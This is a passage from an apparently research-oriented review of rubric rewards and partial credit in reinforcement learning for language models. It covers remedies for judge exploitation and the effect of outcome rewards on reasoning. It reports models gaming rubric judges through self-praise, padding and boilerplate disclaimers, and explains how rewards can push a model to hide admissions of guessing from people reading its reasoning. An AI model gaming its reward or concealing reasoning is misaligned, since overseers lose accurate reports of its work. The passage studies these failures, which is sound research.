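| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
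| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in good responses than in bad ones during the first 60 steps. Models began exploiting a bias sooner when the feature was already more common in good responses, probably because reinforcing those responses also made the feature more common. This pattern comes from only six runs, so it may not hold in general.

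Most features spread quickly once exploitation had begun, but the format spread more slowly. Qwen3-4B produced it in only 66% of attempts when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Changing the size of the bonus had little effect on how fast the format spread.

The self-praise bias took longest to find and did the most damage. Normal training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The score was 44.4 with the planted words and 43.2 with the blessing phrases. A bonus of 0.5 is large, so these runs are better evidence of how exploitation develops than of how often it would happen with an ordinary judge.

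### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge that applies a rubric correctly can still favour a worse response. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model on 500 prompts. With the rubrics in front of them, the panel's judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

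| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The suggested cause is that the rubrics mostly reward including things. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. After training, the model met 42.5% of the "include" criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the "avoid" criteria, down from 51.6%. The average length of its responses rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

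Safety disclaimers increased the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Shan and Shao point out that a model can meet such criteria with boilerplate, without any real reasoning about safety.

This evidence is correlational. On a given prompt, responses that met more "include" criteria also tended to be longer and to contain more false claims. The proportion of false claims did not rise, so the extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims. Training a model on rubrics with a different balance would test the explanation directly, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not do this.

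They repeated the evaluation on HealthBench prompts, whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding problems. The overall rating, which is given without a rubric, fell by 0.24 points there, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts. They consider the smaller drop consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but the model had never trained on those rubrics, so their balance can't explain the difference.

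The reference judges are also models. On about 3,200 expert medical verdicts, the panel's members scored 80 to 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76. That test covered verdicts on single criteria, not overall preferences. The instructions for the overall ratings were to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response, which may have favoured the original model. Each training setup was also run only once.

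*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same reversal in medicine. Two judges, comparing responses without a rubric, preferred the untrained model's in 66% and 94% of medical pairs. The judges disagreed in science, where one preferred the untrained model's responses in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained model's.

### Buying back points with cheap criteria

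*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum, because points for easy criteria can offset a missed key decision. Training with the sum raised the HealthBench score, but the score on separate criteria agreed by physicians, such as whether the response clearly states an emergency referral, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

Before training, the researchers tested this incentive by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3.

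Length alone did not explain the fall, since cutting the trained model's answers by 42% left the physicians' score unchanged. When the researchers kept the wording of the criteria but gave credit only for meeting every criterion in a group, they recovered about a third of the loss. Both explanations may be right, since adding content is an easy way to earn reward if most criteria reward inclusion and their points are added together.

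### What the remedies achieved

Two proposed remedies change the rubric without requiring a stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out random criteria at each training step. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests each rubric with deliberately bad answers before training and repairs the gaps it finds. The effects below come from different experiments and measures, so they can't be ranked by size.

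| Remedy | Measured effect | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge | Medical exploitation rate of 15–21%, instead of rising to 65% | A more expensive judge for every response |
| Leaving out about half the criteria at random | Late in training, 2 points more on HealthBench-Hard and 7 on ResearchQA (8-billion-parameter model) | No extra judge calls |
| Attacking and repairing rubrics | Rubrics pick the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, against 74.0% for the best other method | Several rounds of model calls per rubric, once |
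| All-or-nothing groups with failure clauses | Score on physicians' criteria of 36.8 instead of 26.0 | Rewriting each rubric once |
| Evidence checks and rubric updates | 2.5 to 3.2 points more on HealthBench-Hard | Extra scoring and repeated revision during training |

In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, using a stronger judge reduced the harm from incomplete rubrics. Overall quality fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. But even the science model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model when the judge had no rubric.

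A cheaper option is to train with a weak judge and use a strong one only for occasional checks. In *Rubric Dropout*, the strong judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, GPT-4o-mini. The strong judge's score for an ordinary science run peaked at 67.5% but averaged 50.4% between steps 400 and 600. Stopping at the peak would have avoided this drop of about 17 points, which is more than any change to the rubric gained in that study.

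Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training that needs no judge. They showed the model the rubric, had it write responses, and measured how likely it was to write the same responses without the rubric. This likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score in all four main runs. The weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so it did not show when to stop.

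**Rubric Dropout** removes a share of a prompt's criteria from the reward at each training step. It removes the same criteria for every response in the group so that their scores remain comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns credit only on some steps.

Dropout slows the decline but does not stop it. By step 600, the strong judge's science score had fallen 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria left out, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The peaks were similar. Removing 60% of the criteria made the medical results slightly worse than they were without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes a good answer.

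Chance may account for some of the gains. Yang, Guo and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter medical model with dropout twice. It averaged 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, while the model without dropout averaged 23.2%.

They also tried removing similarly worded criteria together, since a near-duplicate can keep rewarding the same shortcut. This added 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout in the comparisons they report. The largest gain came from one pair of runs of the 4-billion-parameter medical model, but in the other pair it lowered the score by 1.1 points.

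Rubric Armor uses an attacking model to write an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task. If the answer gets full marks and another model confirms the flaw, a third model revises the rubric to catch it. For example, a rubric that only checks whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia. The revised rubric checks the location too. The process runs for at most seven rounds and stops after three rounds without an accepted change.

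The rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time when the attacker wrote out a bad answer, but only 71.7% when it just described possible flaws. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the gain came from better criteria.

Models trained on the repaired rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, often by a small margin. For example, Qwen3-4B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 42.4%, against 42.2% with the best alternative rubrics. Yang, Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often models exploited the rubrics, so the evidence that their method reduces exploitation is indirect.

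**Negative criteria.** Penalties for padding or false claims would address the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues describe, but their paper leaves that experiment to future work. Existing results suggest that penalties alone are not enough. When Fan and Yoon trained a model on HealthBench, whose rubrics include penalties, the training reward rose while the score from a panel of stronger judges fell. Someone also has to foresee each failure in order to write a penalty for it.

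*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives each group of criteria a failure clause, a stricter rule that cancels all credit for the group if the answer meets a certain condition, such as delaying urgent care. With these clauses, recommending a needless test lowered the reward by 5.8 points in the editing test. The model trained with them recovered 10.8 of the 28 points lost on the physicians' criteria, not much more than with grouping alone, and still scored well below the untrained model's 54.1.

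**Updating the rubric during training.** A fixed rubric can stop distinguishing between responses as the model improves. *RARE* (2026) tracked the share of the original criteria that had come to give all eight responses in a group full credit, and this share rose faster later in training. The researchers then split one training run into two branches, one with the original rubric and one with a revised rubric. After 20 more steps, the branch with the revised rubric scored higher in all three writing styles they tested.

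Other systems differ in when and how they update their rubrics. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) switches to improving its rubric generator when rewards no longer distinguish between responses. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the generator and the model together at every step. *EvoRubric* (2026) keeps a fixed base rubric and adds new criteria to it, which limits how far the reward can drift from its original purpose.

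Fan and Yoon's method updates the rubric during training and checks responses for missing evidence. For each criterion, the judge separately scores whether the response satisfies it, whether the response contains the required content and whether the evidence supports the response. The criterion earns the lowest of the three scores. After each stage of training, the system clarifies ambiguous criteria and gives more weight to types of criteria that the model often fails.

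With Qwen3-4B, freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered the HealthBench-Hard score by 3.2 points, and removing the evidence checks lowered it by 1.2 points. Restarting training with the final rubric recovered only 5% of the method's gain, so the timing of the updates seems to matter. These results come from single runs, and changing only the algorithm sometimes worked about as well. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, Gemma-e2b scored 51.6% with GRPO, 70.8% with Dr. GRPO (a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation), and 72.0% with the full method.

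### How a deterministic binary check differs

A program that compares a final answer with the correct one ignores tone, length and related but wrong content. A model can still defeat such a check, for example by tampering with the tests, but it gets no reward unless the exploit produces a full pass. In a rubric with 20 equally weighted criteria, each criterion wrongly marked as met adds 0.05 to the reward, and GRPO's scaling can magnify that gain. Training can therefore reinforce small exploits one at a time.

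Part of this weakness comes from partial credit and part from the judge. Suppose a response misses three criteria and the judge has a 10% chance of wrongly crediting each one, independently of the others. Under a weighted sum, the response gets some undeserved credit 27% of the time. If the reward required every criterion, the response would get undeserved full marks only 0.1% of the time. Requiring every criterion gives much weaker protection if the judge's errors are correlated.

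An all-or-nothing rubric also can't penalise a false claim that no criterion covers. An exact check of the final answer doesn't penalise such claims either, but it gives the model no reward for adding them.

When a question has a checkable answer, developers can give rubric credit only to correct answers. *LongTraceRL* (2026) does this for questions about long documents. When the researchers also gave rubric credit to wrong answers, the average benchmark score fell from 59.0 to 57.1, and the model tended to list plausible names from the documents instead of working out the answer. Its total training reward was higher than under the original rule, although its separate scores for correct answers and for the rubric were both lower.

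## Whether partial credit changes the reasoning before the answer

Partial credit can affect the reasoning before an answer in three ways. The final score may happen to correlate with the quality of earlier steps, a rubric may grade the written steps directly, or the training algorithm may assign separate credit to each part of a response. The few experiments that varied only the partial credit found little effect on reasoning. Rewards based on grading the written steps had larger effects, probably because a judge reads those steps rather than because the score has more possible values.

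### When a final score tracks the steps

Suppose a problem takes two steps. A model gets the first step right in half of its responses and the second in a tenth, independently. A binary reward gives 1 only if both steps are right, while a partial-credit reward gives 0.5 for each correct step.

| Steps correct | Share of responses | Binary reward | Partial-credit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5% | 1 | 1 |
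| First only | 45% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second only | 5% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 45% | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between a step and the reward measures how reliably the reward rises when the step is right. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. For the first step,

binary reward: (0.05 − 0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.218) ≈ 0.23

partial-credit reward: (0.275 − 0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.292) ≈ 0.86

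Under the binary reward, nine in ten responses with a correct first step get no reward because the second step fails, so partial credit gives a much clearer signal about the first step. But partial credit also lowers the correlation between the reward and the correctness of the second step from 0.69 to 0.51, so it shifts some of the training signal from the hard step to the easy one.

Now suppose half of the responses also contain a false remark that has no effect on the score and is no more common in good responses than in bad ones. The average reward is the same with and without the remark, 0.05 under the binary reward and 0.30 under partial credit, so the remark's covariance and correlation with the reward are both zero. Chance may reinforce the remark in one group and discourage it in the next, but training puts no consistent pressure on it, however many values the score can take. That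 would change only if the remark tended to appear alongside errors that lower the score.

### Credit for a partly correct schedule

Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, tested partial credit on problems where they could also check the method. In one task, the model sees a table of activities with start and end times and must choose the largest set of activities that do not overlap. It lists the chosen activities in order of end time, then states how many there are. The standard method is to sort all the activities by end time and repeatedly take the next one that fits. Half of the problems included a hint describing this method.

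The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and three rewards. The first checked only the number of activities. The second gave 1 for exactly the right list and 0 otherwise. The third gave partial credit, equal to the share of the list that was correct before the first mistake, minus 0.1 if the list had the wrong length. If the right list is 5, 2, 4, then 5, 2, 3 scores 0.67, and 2, 4 scores 0 because its first entry is wrong.

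The table gives results on held-out problems. In the middle columns, the model's answer is the most common one among 256 responses.

| Reward | Number correct | List correct | All activities sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24% | 0.4% | 0.17% |
| Number only | 68% | 34% | 0.43% |
| Exact list | 74% | 72% | 2.01% |
| Partial credit for the list | 75% | 71% | 1.85% |

Scoring the list instead of only its length doubled the share of correct lists, but giving partial credit for the list made no difference.

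Scores improved, but the model usually found the right schedule without first writing the correctly sorted list that the intended method calls for. Responses often opened with a list that the model presented as sorted, but the order was exactly right in only about 2% of cases. That figure somewhat understates how much the model sorted, because it counts a response as wrong if the researchers' program could not find a sorted list in it. It also counts harmless mistakes, such as misordering two activities that the model never selects. The longest correctly ordered run grew from 29% of the activities with the number-only reward to 52% with the exact-list reward and 44% with partial credit.

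Rewarding only the sorting step was worse. The model learned to give the sorted list as its final answer, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. After 10 such updates, it could recover if the researchers switched to the number-only reward, but after 30 it no longer improved even on the training problems. Combining the sorting reward with the other two restored accuracy but did not improve the sorting.

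The second task was to find the longest increasing sequence in a column of numbers. With partial credit, the model gave the right length more often than with the exact-list reward (70% against 63%) and the right list slightly less often (40% against 42%). With a reward for the length alone, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates and gave only short answers.

Alam and Rastogi also found that simple features of the numbers predicted the trained models' answers well, which they take as a sign of shortcuts. This evidence is weak because some of those features are good estimates of the right length, so they would also predict the answers of a model that solved the problem properly.

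These comparisons between exact-list and partial-credit rewards test partial credit itself, though with only one model and two kinds of puzzle. Mistral's comparison of code rewards also tests partial credit itself. It found that answers grew longer more slowly under a proportional reward, but it measured the amount of reasoning, not its quality. The studies in the next two parts concern outcome rewards in general.

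### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

Researchers noticed early that rewarding the final answer can leave mistakes in the reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths in two main ways. The model either repeatedly sampled solutions and learned from those that reached the right answer, or imitated worked solutions written by people.

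The model trained on final answers gave wrong answers 23.5% of the time, about as often as the model trained on worked solutions (22.3%). But when people checked solutions with correct answers, they found a reasoning error in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's. One solution reached the right number of face masks after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". The checkers often disagreed. The error rates fall to 7.9% and 4.8% if both checkers had to see an error, and rise to 31.7% and 18.0% if one was enough.

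A graded score did better in the same study. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a solution's final answer was correct. Its predictions agreed with people's step-by-step labels 85% of the time, and with the final-answer labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. Apparently it was easier to recognise a bad step than to work out the answer. When the researchers trained the maths model on the solutions this reward model rated highest, errors behind correct answers fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. (Both of those models also used a reward model to choose among their answers.)

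This score is a probability between 0 and 1, but the improvement probably came from including the steps in the scorer's input. Uesato and colleagues did not try converting the scorer's predictions to pass or fail. They also warn that maths may be a favourable case, because wrong steps seldom lead to a right answer there.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned that last point into a theorem. Let s be the share of responses with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. With a binary reward and a very large group,

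average GRPO advantage of correct reasoning = (1 − s)(α − β) / σ

average GRPO advantage of flawed reasoning = −s(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, training favours correct reasoning on average, even though nobody checks it.

With s = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the average advantage is +1.00 for sound responses and −0.43 for flawed ones. But the theorem concerns only averages, and a flawed response that reaches the right answer gets an advantage of +1.20, the same as a sound response that does. In this example, 34% of the right answers come from flawed reasoning. The theorem's conclusion also fails when α is not greater than β. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a model's biases may lead it to the right answer for the wrong reason, and that training can then reinforce those biases.

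The proof uses only average rewards, so it extends to partial credit if α and β are redefined as average scores. The condition is then harder to guarantee. Suppose that sound attempts at a programming problem pass 60% of the tests on average and a tenth of them pass every test, while a flawed approach always passes 70%. Rewarding the pass rate favours the flawed approach, even though a binary reward would favour the sound reasoning. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' experiments, wrong approaches often outscored programs that needed only a small fix.

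Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on binary rewards for maths. Earlier work had found that a base model can match or overtake its trained version when both get many attempts, which suggested that training only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Wen and colleagues replaced pass@k with a stricter measure that counts a correct answer only if a judge also accepts the reasoning. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 competition problems at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They conclude that many of the base model's correct answers were lucky.

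The difference was less clear on two easier sets, and there was no improvement on a set with many physics problems. The researchers ran the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, several times on each response and spot-checked its judgments by hand. In their own training run, the share of right answers with correct reasoning rose from the start. After 180 updates, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial share of those answers still had flawed reasoning.

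### Replies from 2026

Later results are less encouraging. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) found that an outcome reward raised accuracy on visual questions only by making correct answers with inconsistent reasoning much more common. The model answered 47.4% of questions correctly with consistent reasoning, compared with 54.7% when the reward also ranked the reasoning of correct responses. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) examined problems on which models sometimes answer correctly but fail to improve. The reasoning behind those correct answers was poor throughout training.

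Two other papers question how much training improves reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concluded that training changed what a model wrote but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the losses over many attempts are real. On problems a model rarely solves, it can settle on a wrong approach during training before it samples a right one. Such losses are compatible with Wen and colleagues' result, since a model can lose some rare correct solutions along with many lucky guesses. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), lists contaminated test data, benchmark design and the quality of the starting model among the reasons studies disagree.

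Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, asked a different question, which was whether the answer depends on the reasoning at all. They used two measures:

- *Causal importance.* They cut the reasoning off at each token, make the model answer at once, and measure how far the probability of its final answer differs from the probability after the full reasoning. If the answer is just as likely from the beginning, causal importance is close to zero.
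- *Sufficiency.* They delete the answer from the reasoning and show the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the second model gives the same answer both times.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks, such as geometry and matrix puzzles. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well. The reward may have failed to improve the reasoning on those tasks because the model did not need to reason to answer them.

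This may explain part of the disagreement with Wen and colleagues, who studied competition maths, where a model can rarely reach the answer without working through the problem. Yu and colleagues used tasks whose scoring rules can return values between 0 and 1, so some rewards may have included partial credit. They did not compare this scoring with a binary version.

### Pressure on reasoning that nobody scores

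A reward for the answer can also shape reasoning that nobody scores, because the answer depends on that reasoning.

Suppose a rubric gives 0.2 for a confident tone, and the judge sees only the final answer. In half of the responses, the model writes in its reasoning that it is guessing. The final answer also mentions the guess in 80% of the responses with such a note and 10% of those without one, and it gets no credit for tone when it does. The average credit is therefore 0.04 with the note and 0.18 without it, so training makes the note less common even though no criterion covers the reasoning. The model may still guess, but a person who reads its reasoning will be less likely to find out.

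Partial credit can strengthen this pressure. If the reward required every criterion and only 5% of responses met all the others, the average difference would be 0.035 instead of 0.14, before any rescaling. The link that lets the reward reinforce a correct first step also lets it reinforce hiding something. There may be a second link, because the same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so a style it learns for one may spread to the other.

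Reasoning can also become harder to read when the reward does not depend on how readable it is. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examined 14 models and found that three trained with outcome rewards, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. The paper compares finished models, so it cannot isolate the effect of the reward, and it does not examine partial credit separately.

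### Where an outcome rubric becomes process supervision

Rubrics can influence reasoning more directly. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) divides criteria into factual criteria, which cover the final answer, and process criteria, which cover steps needed to reach it, such as stating that the derivative of sin(x) is cos(x).

A rubric supervises only the outcome if changing a written step, with the final answer fixed, can never change the score. If the score can change, the rubric supervises the process. It is also a process reward, meaning a reward for individual steps, if the credit goes to those steps rather than to the response as a whole.

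| Reward | Can a changed step alter the score when the answer stays the same? | Text that receives the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | No | Whole response |
| Rubric with factual criteria only | No | Whole response |
| Rubric with process criteria, one total | Yes | Whole response |
| Rubric with process criteria, credit by step | Yes | The step concerned |

The rubric in the third row supervises the process but is still an outcome reward. Unlike a binary answer check or a pass rate, it can discourage a bad step that does not affect the answer.

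The text shown to the judge matters as much as the wording of the criteria. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only on whether final answers were correct, but its scores also came to reflect whether the reasoning steps were correct, because it read them. If a judge sees the whole response, the reasoning may likewise influence its verdict on a factual criterion. Even when the answer is a written proof, any private reasoning before it can remain unscored.

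*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) trained models with a rubric score for the whole written solution. The criteria targeted specific faults such as "miracle steps", which are leaps to a correct result without a valid derivation. This reduced miracle steps by 71% and gave better results than an answer-only reward on four maths benchmarks. The rubric reward both gives partial credit and assesses the whole solution instead of only the answer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of partial credit. Yu and colleagues had a similar result without a rubric. Adding their causal importance or sufficiency score to the reward raised both measures and left accuracy about the same.

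### Credit for part of a response

A single total score for a solution reinforces its good and bad steps alike. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* used a judge to check every step in about 1,000 maths solutions from Qwen3-8B. In solutions with a correct answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and half of those solutions contained at least one wrong step. In solutions with an incorrect answer, 49.9% of the steps were right. Partial credit alone cannot fix this, because it changes the size of the score but still applies it to every step.

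In *V-Rubrics*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to limit credit to the relevant text. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images, using rubrics in which 59% of the criteria concern what the image shows, 29% the reasoning and 12% the instructions. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met and quotes the sentence that decided its verdict. The algorithm compares the verdicts on that criterion across the group, then applies the resulting advantage to all the text up to the end of the quoted sentence. A separate reward for the correct answer applies to the whole response.

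| Reward | Where the rubric credit goes | Average score on general and academic benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | None | 66.25 |
| Answer and rubric | Whole response | 67.74 |
| Answer and rubric | Text up to the deciding sentence | 68.04 |

Most of the gain appeared when the rubric was added, and limiting the credit added only 0.30 points. That 0.30 has two possible causes, because the version that limits credit also rescales each criterion separately before adding them up. The rubric and answer-only runs also used different batch sizes, so the difference between them may not come from the reward alone. All three scores measure whether answers are right, so they don't show whether the reasoning improved.

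The method assigns credit only roughly. If one criterion depends on the second sentence and another on the fifth, the first two sentences receive credit or blame for both. Early text therefore receives credit or blame for all later criteria, even those unrelated to it. Tian and colleagues themselves call the rule a coarse heuristic.

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* assigns credit more precisely, using a judge that links each criterion to a numbered step so that only that step receives the credit. Compared with a single rubric total, this raised average maths accuracy from 68.96% to 72.53% with an 8-billion-parameter model and from 73.06% to 75.81% with a 32-billion-parameter one. The smaller model also gave a correct answer with no faulty steps on 14 of 30 competition problems, compared with 10 of 29 under the single total. The sample is small, and there is no matching figure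 for a model trained on answers alone. The method also compares step 3 of one response with step 3 of another, even if the two steps do different things.

Grading the steps can encourage a model to write steps that look good. When the reward was a single rubric total, self-correction phrases rose from about 1 to 25 per response, and nearly half of the responses repeated themselves in loops. Assigning credit by step reduced the average to 15 phrases and the share of looping responses to 26.5%. The untrained model looped more often, in 56.8% of responses, but rarely used such phrases, so training with the rubric seems to have changed the kind of repetition more than it caused repetition.

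Credit for steps does not replace a reward for the answer. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school maths and found that a process reward alone often led to contradictory reasoning, with steps that looked plausible individually but did not fit together. Alam and Rastogi's model failed when they rewarded only its sorting, because the reward did not depend on solving the problem. Both methods that direct rubric credit to part of a response keep a separate reward for the correct answer, which carries half the weight in V-Rubrics.
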